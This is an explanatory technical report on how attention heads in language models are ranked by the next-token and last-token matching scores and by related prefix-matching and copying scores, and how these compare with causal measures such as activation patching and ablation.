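# Next-token and last-token matching scores for ranking attention heads, and how they compare with causal scores

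## What an attention head does, and two ways to score it

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information from one place in a text to another. Some heads copy text. When a phrase starts to appear a second time, they help the model repeat what followed it the first time. Researchers look for these heads using the next-token matching score and the last-token matching score, which measure where a head attends while the model is repeating text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) introduced both names and compared the scores with causal scores, which measure how the prediction changes when a head's output is changed.

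Attention scores take little compute, but causal scores take a lot, particularly in large models. If both kinds picked out the same heads, there would be little reason to compute causal scores.

### Tokens, layers and the running state

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token, but rarer words often split into several. In the examples of Feucht and colleagues, "windowpane" becomes *window*, *p*, *ane*, and "waxwing" becomes *w*, *ax*, *wing*. Some fragments, like the *p* in "windowpane", mean nothing on their own, so the model has to combine all the fragments to get the word's meaning.

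When a word is split into several tokens, a copying head has two sensible places to attend. A head that copies one token at a time needs to attend to the next token, while a head that copies the whole word would do better attending to the last one, because the model has read the entire word only at that point. Several earlier studies had also found that models keep information about a multi-token word at its end.

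At every position the model predicts the next token. It computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities, so raising one token's logit makes that token more likely and the others less likely.

Between input and prediction, each position in the text has a running state, a long vector that starts out representing the token at that position. Every layer reads these running states and adds something to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running state the residual stream. A standard layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a block that processes each position separately. Only the heads carry information between positions, so any copying from earlier text has to go through them. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs independently, so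 a researcher can alter one without changing the others in that layer.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

Suppose a head is working at position $i$, whose running state is $x_i$. It multiplies $x_i$ by a learned matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. For each position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The match between query and key sets the attention weight:

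$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vector, and the softmax function turns the list of match scores into positive weights that add up to one. To say that a head attends to a token means that the token's position gets a large weight. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, and a last matrix, the output projection $W_O$, converts the average into a vector that the head adds to the running state at position $i$:

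$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

The second form shows that a head has two separable halves. The query-key half ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) determines which positions the head attends to, and the value-output half ($W_V$ and $W_O$) determines what it outputs when it attends to them. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the halves separately with a thought experiment in which we run the model once, save all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. The second run doesn't need the query-key half, so each head just applies a fixed linear map to the vectors at the positions the saved weights select.

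Attention weights therefore describe only half of a head. In an invented example, a model is choosing between "cat" and "dog" as the next token, with equal logits, so each has a probability of 50%. Two heads both put 0.9 of their attention on an earlier "cat" and 0.1 on the first token of the text, which contributes nothing. The value-output half of the first head turns "cat" into a vector that adds 2 to the logit for "cat", while the second head's vector subtracts 2. Acting alone, the first head raises the logit by $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, which lifts the probability of "cat" to about 86%. The second head lowers the logit by the same amount, which reduces the probability to about 14%. A score based only on attention would be the same for both heads.

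*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head of the second sort in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. When earlier layers already favour a token that has appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers might favour "love", and the head would lower its logit, making "war" more likely. The researchers examined cases in ordinary web text where the head attended strongly to a token, and in 78% of them that token was among the ten whose logits the head reduced most.

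### How two heads copy a token

In the sequence A B ... A, where A and B are any two tokens, a model that can copy should predict B next, because B followed A earlier.

One head working alone on the raw tokens cannot find B by this rule. The attention weight on B depends on the running state at B and the running state at the second A, and at the start of the computation the running state at B contains nothing about which token came before it. The model needs two heads in different layers:

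1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from each position to the one before it. At B it attends to A and writes A's identity into B's running state.
2. An induction head, in a later layer, works at the second A. Its query represents A, and its keys represent the identity of each position's preceding token. The key at B matches, so the head attends to B. Its value-output half then carries over B's own identity and raises the logit for B.

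In *w ax wing ... w*, the induction head at the second *w* attends to *ax*. The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it also works on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowledge of the language doesn't help. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses such strings to define an induction head by two properties, prefix matching and copying. Prefix matching means attending to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and copying means raising the logit of the token attended to.

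Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the mechanism in two-layer models made only of attention heads, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He replaced each head's attention weights with idealised ones and measured how much of the performance lost by removing the head this recovered. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule of attending to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, recovered about 65%, and letting the rule match two preceding tokens added another 10%. The two-step account therefore describes the previous-token head almost perfectly and the induction head fairly well.

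A head can score high on one of the two defining properties and low on the other. Olsson and colleagues report three induction heads in a 40-layer model with prefix-matching scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94. Their respective copying scores were 0.89, 0.20 and 0.69, so the head with the lowest prefix-matching score had the highest copying score. These heads were hand-picked, so they don't show a general trend. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues also found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but negatively on copying.

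### Reading the weights and changing the output

An observational measure scores a head by its attention weights, without altering them. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, records the head's attention weight from the position where the model makes its prediction to the token of interest, and averages this weight over many prompts. Each run gives the weights for every head.

An interventional measure changes the head's output and compares the model's predictions with and without the change. One such method is activation patching, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes as the basic tool for turning a hypothesis about a model's mechanism into a causal test. It needs a clean prompt, A B ... A, after which the model predicts B, and a corrupted prompt, C D ... A, which gives no basis for predicting B. The researcher saves the head's output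 at the last position of the clean run, then runs the corrupted prompt with the saved output in place of the head's own. If the probability of B rises from 1% to 6% (invented figures), the head's score is 0.05.

Ablation removes a head's output. Zero-ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros. This is simple, but later layers may never receive such an input normally, and *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for interpreting reward models, warns that the resulting errors are inherent to the method. Mean-ablation replaces the output with the head's average over a set of ordinary texts, which removes what is specific to the prompt while keeping the input to later layers closer to normal.

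Patching a head in and ablating it answer different questions. In the terms of *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), moving clean activations into a corrupted run tests which of them are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and moving corrupted activations into a clean run tests which are necessary to keep it. Ablation is also a test of need. ("Sufficient" is a generous word for a rise from 1% to 6%. What such a rise establishes is that the head's output can push the prediction towards B without help from the other heads' clean outputs.)

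In the induction mechanism, the previous-token head is necessary because without it, nothing marks B as the token that followed A, and the induction head has nothing to match. But patching the previous-token head's clean output into the corrupted prompt does not restore B. At the second position, that output would mark D as the token that followed A, so the induction head would copy D.

Suppose a model has two induction heads that both copy B. Patching either one into the corrupted prompt raises the probability of B, but ablating either one from the clean prompt may do almost nothing, because the other still supplies the answer. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in their review of this literature, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, that such redundancy makes both heads look unimportant when they are removed one at a time, even if removing both would do serious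 damage. For reasons like these, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining the methods, and counts it as strong evidence when patching restores a behaviour and ablation destroys it.

Researchers can also use observation for one part of a circuit and intervention for another. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines small masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. In a representative run, mean-ablation showed that two first-layer heads mattered far more for induction than the rest. One attended to the hidden token's left neighbour and the other to its right neighbour. Attention alone was enough to distinguish the induction heads in the next layer, which placed between 0.25 and 0.70 of their attention on the token to be copied, while the next-highest head placed about 0.03 there.

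Interventions take more compute because each head needs its own run. The largest model that Olsson and colleagues studied has 40 layers of 40 heads, so testing the heads one at a time takes 1,600 runs over all the test prompts. They measured attention in all their models but ablated heads only in the small ones.

### Ranking heads by a score

Each of these measures gives every head a score, and the highest-scoring heads are the candidates for the behaviour in question. A researcher can compare two measures by counting how many heads appear in both top-k lists, which contain the k highest-scoring heads under each measure. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. A rank correlation does the same with ranks instead of scores, so a few very large scores cannot dominate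 it.

Two scores can correlate well across a thousand heads but have little overlap in their top ten, because the correlation may come from several hundred heads that score low on both.

There is some reason to expect attention to predict copying. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, and that the link was stronger among the highest-scoring heads. But Kadem and Zheng describe ablation studies from 2019 in which the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important, and removing some prominent heads had a negligible effect. Those studies measured how strongly a head attends in general. A matching score measures whether the head attends to the one token that copying requires, so it could succeed where average attention failed. We need to test whether attention alone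 can identify the heads whose output makes the model copy.

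## The prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens

The usual attention test for induction heads is the prefix-matching score, which comes from Olsson and colleagues (2022). Other papers call it the induction score, and Feucht and colleagues call it the next-token matching score. The model reads a string of random tokens twice in a row, so the token that followed each token in the first copy follows it again in the second. The score is a head's average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

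In ordinary text, a head can attend to the correct next token without matching the prefix. Suppose a recipe contains the word "pepper" and, later, the words "salt and". A head that attends to any earlier word likely to come next would attend to "pepper", even if "salt and" had never occurred before. Olsson and colleagues used random tokens to rule out such heads. In a random string, no token is more likely to follow than any other, so the only clue to the next token is what followed the current token when it last appeared.

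### Calculating the score by hand

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give a formula for the score that is equivalent to

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in one copy and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. Position $N+k$, in the second copy, holds the same token as position $k$ in the first, so $k+1$ is the position just after the earlier occurrence.

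For the text A B C D A B C D, $N$ is 4 and $k$ runs from 1 to 3:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(a_{5,2} + a_{6,3} + a_{7,4}\right)$$

These are the weights from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and from the second C to the first D. If a head's weights were, for example, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its score would be their mean, 0.8. The sum leaves out the second D because the text ends there, so the model has nothing left to copy.

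A head that spread its attention evenly over every token so far would put 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7 on the same tokens, for a score of 0.17. With 1,000 tokens in each copy, as Bajaj and colleagues use, the same head would score about 0.0007. A score of 0.17 would therefore be no evidence of prefix matching on the short text, but on the long one it would be about 245 times the score from even attention.

### Which token the score rewards

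Published definitions differ on which token a head should attend to. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measures attention to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence, as Bajaj and colleagues do. But *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the prefix-matching score as attention from the second A to the first A. On A B C D A B C D, that would mean averaging $a_{5,1}$, $a_{6,2}$ and $a_{7,3}$.

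The difference matters because some heads attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token. Wang and colleagues found two in GPT-2 Small and called them duplicate-token heads. A duplicate-token head would score high on Hoogland and colleagues' definition and close to zero on the formula above, while an induction head would do the reverse.

I suspect the error is in Hoogland and colleagues' description, not their measurements. They tracked a small two-layer model through training, and the two heads whose scores rose had begun to read the output of previous-token heads. An induction head needs that input, but a duplicate-token head can compare the two A tokens directly.

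They attribute their definition to Olsson and colleagues, whose own wording is inconsistent. Olsson and colleagues define prefix matching as attending to "previous tokens that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens". In A B ... A, that literally means whatever came before the first A, but their next sentence explains that the head attends to the token that induction would predict, which is B. Their recipe for the score has the same error. Their change log shows that they introduced the error in September 2022, when they replaced the phrase "tokens that were preceded by the current token" because they thought it was a mistake. The original phrase was right, because A precedes B.

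The prefix-matching score almost certainly measured attention to B. In the paper's small attention-only models, it correlated well with a second measure calculated from the model weights alone. That second measure is high when a head matches the current token against the token *before* the position it attends to, and a head that does this attends to B.

### Lengths, repeats and averages

Papers use different texts even when they agree on the target. The last column of the table below gives the approximate score of a head that attends evenly to all tokens, calculated from each paper's set-up.

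| Study | Text | Copies | Even attention would score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common | 4 | 0.03 |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary | 2 | 0.007 |
| Hoogland and colleagues | 128 tokens, random except for one planted A B ... A | none | 0.01 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 common tokens | 2 | 0.0007 |

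The figure for Olsson and colleagues depends on how they averaged, which their recipe leaves unclear. They must have either summed each token's attention over the earlier copies or counted only one of those copies, because they report a head with a score of 0.94. Taken literally, the recipe averages each attention weight separately, and no head could then score above 0.5. With four copies, a token in the last copy has three earlier occurrences and so three successors to attend to. The 75 tokens in the last three copies would therefore supply 150 weights that add up to at most 75.

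The scores that Bajaj and colleagues report are also hard to reconcile with their formula. Their averages over all the heads in a model run from 0.26 (Qwen2.5-7B) to 0.54 (the base version of Mistral-7B), and most heads within a model have similar scores. Under the formula, this would mean that the typical head in Mistral puts about half its attention on a single token out of more than a thousand. Olsson and colleagues, by contrast, found a subset of heads that stood out from the rest. Bajaj and colleagues may have rescaled their values without including this step in the formula. Rescaling need not affect the ranking of heads within a model, but it would make a cut-off such as 0.3 useless across papers.

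Planting a single pair also tests something slightly different from repeating the whole string. Olsson and colleagues often saw induction heads that match several preceding tokens instead of one. In a full repeat, these heads can match after the first few tokens of the second copy. With a planted pair, only one token matches and its neighbours are random, so these heads may score low. But planting varies the distance between the two As. In a full repeat that distance is constant, so a head that always attended a fixed number of positions back could in principle get a perfect score.

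### The copying score

Olsson and colleagues' definition requires a head to raise B's logit as well as attend to B. They measured this second requirement with a separate copying score on 25 random tokens. They took the vector that a head adds to the running state and converted it directly into changes in the logits, skipping all later layers. They then subtracted the average change and set negative values to zero. The score depends on the attended token's share of the remaining increase. It ranges from −1, when the head raises only other tokens' logits, to 1, when it raises only the attended token's logit.

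A head must both match prefixes and copy to count as an induction head, because it has to find B and then push the prediction towards B. Many heads copy whatever they attend to, and such heads exist even in one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads. A few heads in the paper's larger models matched prefixes but had negative copying scores, so they do not count as induction heads.

A negative copying score cannot identify copy suppression of the kind that McDougall and colleagues described in GPT-2 Small. The calculation sets reductions in logits to zero, so a head that lowers B's logit gets the same score as a head that leaves it unchanged and raises another token's logit.

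The copying score skips the later layers, so it can also miss a head's usefulness. Of the three heads that Olsson and colleagues picked out in their 40-layer model, the one with a low copying score of 0.20 turned out to help with translation. On parallel sentences in English, French and German, it attended to the next word to translate. It did not always raise the translated word's logit directly, and the researchers guessed that later layers had to process its output first.

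The copying score is still an observational measure, so it cannot show whether the prediction depends on that head.

### What the 2022 ablations showed

Olsson and colleagues ablated heads one at a time in models of one to six layers, some with only attention layers and some that also had MLP layers. They measured the effect on in-context learning, meaning how much better the model predicts late tokens than early ones. They calculated this as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. After the point in training where induction heads form, the loss was about 0.4 lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, so the model gave the correct token roughly one and a half times as much probability at the later position.

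For each ablation, they set the head's output to zero and froze all attention weights at their values from a normal run. This separates the information the head passes on from its influence on where later heads attend. The method is therefore a poor test of previous-token heads, which contribute to induction by steering a later head's attention.

In the small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the time they formed until the end of training. Removing most other heads increased in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues think this is because some tokens can be predicted both from general knowledge of the language and from earlier text, so damaging the general knowledge leaves more for copying to contribute.

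There were two exceptions. In a six-layer model with standard blocks, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect from removing the others. In a six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that was not an induction head had much the same effect as removing the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues could not explain either case. A ranking by prefix matching would have placed the first head too high and missed the second.

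They did not ablate their larger models, which ran up to 13 billion parameters, so for those they relied mainly on timing. Induction heads appeared during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improved sharply. However, they had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, against 200 for each small one, so the timing is much less precise. The two changes could also have a common cause. For example, the model may be learning at that point to make its layers work together, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at once.

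"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested whether the timing of in-context learning depends on induction by changing the architecture. Each head could blend the key at one position with the key at the previous position, which gives a single layer what it needs for induction. One-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, then acquired it, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that induction is enough to improve in-context learning in a small model, but a large model may have other ways of achieving the same improvement.

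In 2022, Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational in large ones. Researchers have since ablated high-scoring heads in models with several billion parameters.

### Two induction heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues worked in the opposite order, finding induction heads through an intervention and then checking their attention. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. For example, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's effect on chosen later components while holding its other effects fixed. This led them to heads 5.5 and 6.9 (layer first, then head, both counted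 from zero), which attend from the second "John" to the word after the first "John".

An induction head should attend this way, so they ran the model on repeated random tokens. The two heads they had found by intervening on real sentences were among the five with the highest induction scores out of the model's 144. Both also raised the logit of the token to be copied.

In those sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the two heads, together with the duplicate-token heads, passed on the position of the first "John". Later heads used this to make the model less likely to repeat his name. The two heads were not copying, because that would have meant promoting the word after the first "John", which doesn't help the model choose "Mary". When Wang and colleagues changed only the position information in these outputs, the model's preference for the correct name fell by at least 88% as much as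 when they intervened on the later heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

A high score also doesn't show how a head finds its target. Olsson and colleagues had seen signs in GPT-2 of a second mechanism that would give the same score, in which an earlier head passes on the position of the first A and the induction head attends to the next position. Wang and colleagues looked for an earlier head doing this for heads 5.5 and 6.9 and found no significant effect.

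### When a token has several earlier successors

A text with two copies gives each token only one earlier successor, so it cannot show which successor a head would attend to most if there were several. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and examined five induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and another about equally to all of them. A fourth also spread its attention across the repetitions, but included the tokens around each match.

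Some of the heads were also sensitive to context. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the third repetition, so that its word order no longer predicted anything, two heads almost stopped attending to it. They then showed three different scrambled versions of the phrase three times each, in mixed order. Every token had several earlier successors, but only those from the same version helped predict the next token. Most of the heads attended more to the matching version. One of them spread its attention over all the versions at first, and focused on the matching one only after the first three phrases.

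The prefix-matching score can hide these differences. Suppose a token has three earlier successors. From earliest to latest, one head gives them weights of 0, 0 and 0.9, a second gives 0.3 to each, and a third gives 0.9, 0 and 0. Adding up the weights gives all three heads a score of 0.9. Counting only the latest successor gives them 0.9, 0.3 and 0, so the third head would not look like an induction head.

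Saanum and Schulz chose heads whose attention resembled that of one typical induction head, and did not rank all of the model's heads by prefix matching. They also did not change any head's output, so it remains unclear how much these preferences affect the model's predictions.

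## How the next-token and last-token matching scores are computed

The prefix-matching score can miss a head that copies a whole word at once. If a text contains "the windowpane" and then "the" appears again, such a head should attend to the word's last token, *ane*, not its first, *window*. Feucht and colleagues added the last-token matching score to find these heads.

### Word meaning at the last token

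In earlier studies of factual recall, Meng and colleagues (2022) and Geva and colleagues (2023) found that models store information about a name at its last token. Because of such studies, Feucht and colleagues expected whole-word copiers to attend to the last token.

Detokenization is the step in which a model combines a word's tokens into one meaning. In a 2024 paper on "token erasure", Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues found that in early layers, the running state at the last token of a word or name loses information about the tokens before it. This may be a trace of detokenization, since they suspected that the model was replacing the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word.

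The project page for *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* illustrates this more directly. Feucht and colleagues took the heads they had identified as whole-word copiers and combined their value-output halves into a single matrix. They applied this matrix to the running state at *inals*, the last token of "cardinals", and converted the result into tokens. Depending on the prompt, the tokens related to sport, Catholicism or birds. The running state at *inals* therefore contained the meaning of "cardinals" in each prompt, and the value-output halves of these heads could extract it.

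None of this explains how a head would find *ane* from the second "the". A previous-token head would mark *ane* with *p*, which doesn't match "the". For a whole-word copier to find its target by matching, the running state at *ane* must also hold information about what came before the whole word. The last-token matching score doesn't test for this information, because it only measures whether the head attends to *ane*.

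### Building the two prompts

Feucht and colleagues build the prompt for the last-token matching score in four steps:

1. Take $n$ random tokens. They pick a document at random from the Pile, a large collection of text, split it into tokens and shuffle them. This keeps out tokens that the model rarely saw in training, which could distort the results.
2. Add a name of two to five tokens, with each length equally common. The names come from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as "Paul Chambers plays bass", and are the subjects of those facts.
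3. Add a newline.
4. Repeat the same $n$ random tokens and stop.

The prompt ends just before the name would appear again, so a model that can copy should predict the name's first token. The prompt for the next-token matching score is the same except that a span of random tokens replaces the name.

Here are two small versions with $n = 3$. "Windowpane" stands in for a CounterFact name, and the other tokens are invented.

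| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a word | lamp | 7 | of | window | p | ane | newline | lamp | 7 | of |
| With a random span | lamp | 7 | of | tree | ing | blue | newline | lamp | 7 | of |

Both scores use a head's attention from the final token, the second "of" at position 10. The last-token matching score uses the head's attention to *ane* at position 6 in the first prompt, and the next-token matching score uses its attention to *tree* at position 4 in the second.

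Write $c_1 \dots c_m$ for the tokens of a name, $r_1 \dots r_m$ for those of a random span, and $x'_n$ for the final token of the prompt. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the scores are

$$\mathrm{LastTokenMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \tilde{A}^{(l,h)}[x'_n, c_m]$$

$$\mathrm{NextTokenMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \tilde{A}^{(l,h)}[x'_n, r_1]$$

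where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of names, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of random spans, and $\tilde{A}$ is the head's attention after value weighting, which the next part of this section explains. The square brackets give the position the head attends from and then the position it attends to. If a head's weighted attention to the last token were 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45 in three prompts with different names, its last-token matching score would be 0.60. For the scores they plot for Llama-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues averaged over 2,048 names.

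The next-token matching score averages a single attention weight from each prompt over many prompts, whereas the older prefix-matching formula averages over nearly every position in the second copy. The weight is taken at a position after the rest of the repeated random tokens, so heads that match several preceding tokens have many tokens to match.

### Why the attention weights need adjusting

A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when the text contains nothing useful to the head. Many heads then put most of their attention on a token that contributes almost nothing, such as the marker at the start of the text. *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (2025) describes how this pattern could reinforce itself in training. Training shrinks the value vector of the token that receives the unneeded attention, so that this attention distorts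 the output less. The smaller vector then makes the token an even better place for unneeded attention.

The raw attention weights of such a head would understate how much of its output comes from the token it is copying. Feucht and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, and rescale the products so that they add up to one:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert}{\sum_k A_{ik}\,\lVert v_k \rVert}$$

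Suppose a head at the second "of" has the following invented weights and value vectors. The row for the other tokens gives their combined weight and assumes their vectors are equally long.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Product | Value-weighted attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of text | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| *ane* | 0.15 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| All others | 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

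The products add up to 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives the last column. With value weighting, this head scores 0.75 for the prompt, whereas on raw attention it would score 0.15 and appear to attend mostly to the start of the text.

The method comes from *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020), which studied BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads attend heavily to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but that changing the amount of this attention didn't affect the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 extracts from Wikipedia and found that the separator's vectors were short where the attention to it was high. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary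 tokens.

Vector lengths still varied among the tokens that one head could attend to. In a typical BERT head, the standard deviation was 22% of the average length. In the head with the greatest variation, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance* (2024) reports that value vectors also differ greatly in length in large language models, so the adjustment is relevant beyond BERT.

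There is also some evidence that weighting by length helps identify the token a head is using. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a model to translate German into English and tried to work out from its attention which German word each English word came from. Choosing the German word with the longest weighted vector matched human judgements better than choosing the one with the highest attention weight.

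### What value weighting hides

Rescaling removes the size of the head's output, so a head whose output is close to zero can still get a moderate matching score. The head in the table gets a vector of length 0.30 from *ane* and scores 0.75. With the same value vectors, a head that put all its attention on *ane* would get a vector of length 2.00, but its score would rise only to 1. A head that put 0.02 of its attention on *ane* and 0.98 on the start of the text would get a vector of length 0.04 from *ane* and still score 0.45. Kobayashi and colleagues used the lengths of the weighted vectors without rescaling, which preserves these differences in size.

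A token with a short value vector can still be important. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance* cites two studies in which removing a few tokens with high attention weights seriously damaged a model's performance. One possible reason is that the attention shifts to the remaining tokens. In the example, the start of the text adds little to the output directly, but it keeps the head's output small by taking attention from the other tokens. If we deleted it and the other tokens' match scores stayed the same, the weight on *ane* would rise from 0.15 to 0.75, making its contribution five times as large.

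A further problem is where to measure the vector. Kobayashi and colleagues measured its length *after* the output projection, using

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O v_j \rVert$$

in the notation of this report, with $W_O$ standing for the part of the layer's output projection that belongs to the head. Feucht and colleagues cite them for the method but describe multiplying by the length of the value vector, with no mention of the output projection.

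The two lengths can give different scores because the output projection may stretch some directions and shrink others. Suppose that a head's value vectors are $(3, 0)$ at *window* and $(0, 3)$ at *ane*, and that its output projection divides the first coordinate by ten and doubles the second. Both vectors have length 3 before the projection, and their lengths are 0.3 and 6 after it. If the head attended equally to both tokens and to nothing else, *ane* would score 0.5 when weighted by the lengths of the value vectors and about 0.95 when weighted by the lengths of the projected vectors.

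The description's omission of the output projection matters more in Llama-3-8b, one of the four models that Feucht and colleagues tested. To save memory, groups of four heads in this model share keys and values, though each head has its own queries and its own part of the output projection. Weighting by value vectors therefore multiplies the attention of all four heads by the same set of lengths. If two of the heads had identical attention weights, they would get identical matching scores, even if one head's projection almost erased the vector from *ane* and the other's enlarged it. In a model without sharing, the value vectors would at least reflect something specific to each head's output.

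Even the projected length doesn't measure the vector's direction, so it can't distinguish a copying head from one that suppresses the token it attends to. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* makes a related criticism of the usual methods for finding retrieval heads, which fetch information from elsewhere in a prompt. Those methods all score a head by its attention, so they miss what information it passes on. This problem is greatest when the answer doesn't repeat the wording of the source. Value weighting helps a little by accounting for how much the head collects from each token, but it doesn't identify what the head collects.

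### Two scores from different material

A head's two scores come from separate prompts, so both can be high. A head could score 0.9 on each by attending to the first token of a random span and the last token of a name, which may be a sensible way to copy. In Llama-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues found a head (11.2, layer first) that ranked third for copying single tokens by causal score but also had a fairly high last-token matching score. Another head (13.23) was among the best at copying whole words but had a next-token matching score of up to 0.20. The researchers suggest that some heads copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word.

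Common English words are usually single tokens, so many of the tokens in the random spans, which are shuffled out of a Pile document, will be complete words. In the example above, *tree* is both the next token and the last token of a word. A head that copied whole words might well attend to it, which would raise the head's next-token matching score even if it never copied token by token.

The bigger difficulty is that two things change between the scores: the position of the target token, and whether the inserted text means anything. The four possible combinations look like this:

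| Inserted text | Attention to its first token | Attention to its last token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random span | Next-token matching score | Neither score |
| Real name | Neither score | Last-token matching score |

Attention to the last token of a *random* span would be a useful control. A head that put 0.6 of its attention on the end of a name and 0.05 on the end of a random span would be responding to something about names, but if both figures were 0.6, the name's meaning would not explain the head's attention. Feucht and colleagues describe no such control for their matching scores. They did use random spans as a baseline for their causal measure of whole-word copying, but that measure tests the effect of a head's output, so its baseline can't serve as a control for attention.

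Measuring attention to the first token of a name would also show whether a head with a modest last-token score still attends more to the end of the name than to the beginning. It would test token-by-token copying on real words too, where matching might be harder because of the loss of earlier-token information that Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues found.

Because the prompt always has the same layout, a head could also find the last token of the name by its position just before the newline. This problem is limited because the model reads from left to right. The running state at *ane* can't contain the fact that a newline follows, so a head can't recognise *ane* by that fact.

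Distance is harder to rule out, because with $n$ random tokens in each copy, the final token of the prompt is always $n + 1$ positions after the last token of the name, however long the name is. In the small example, that distance is 4. As with the older score on a full repeat, a head that always attended that far back would get a perfect last-token matching score. The next-token matching score is safer because the distance to the first token of the span is $n + m$, which changes with the span's length. If the four lengths were equally common, a head that attended a fixed distance back could score no more than 0.25. A model may be unlikely to have a head that always attends exactly $n + 1$ positions back, but varying $n$ from prompt to prompt would exclude the possibility. Moving the name to the middle of the random tokens would not help, since the distance would still be $n + 1$.

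A more plausible false positive is a head that attends to any recognisable name. The CounterFact name is the only part of the prompt chosen for its meaning, and the text around it is shuffled. A head that attended to the ends of names from every position would score well at the final token, but it would attend to the name just as strongly from the second "lamp" or the second "7". A copying head should attend to the name mainly when it is about to come next. Comparing attention from these positions would distinguish the two kinds of head without extra runs of the model.

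Feucht and colleagues do show the expected pattern in a repeated phrase containing "the windowpane", where the word is not surrounded by random tokens. When the phrase repeated, the leading single-token copiers in Llama-2-7b attended to *window*, and the leading whole-word copiers attended to *ane*. But this is one phrase, and they chose the heads by causal score.

### Why last-token scores run lower

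Last-token matching scores are lower overall than next-token matching scores. Feucht and colleagues attribute this to attention spreading across a word's tokens. After *window* and *p*, a model may already predict "windowpane", and would then represent some of the word's meaning at *p*. Some of the heads in their example attended to both *p* and *ane*.

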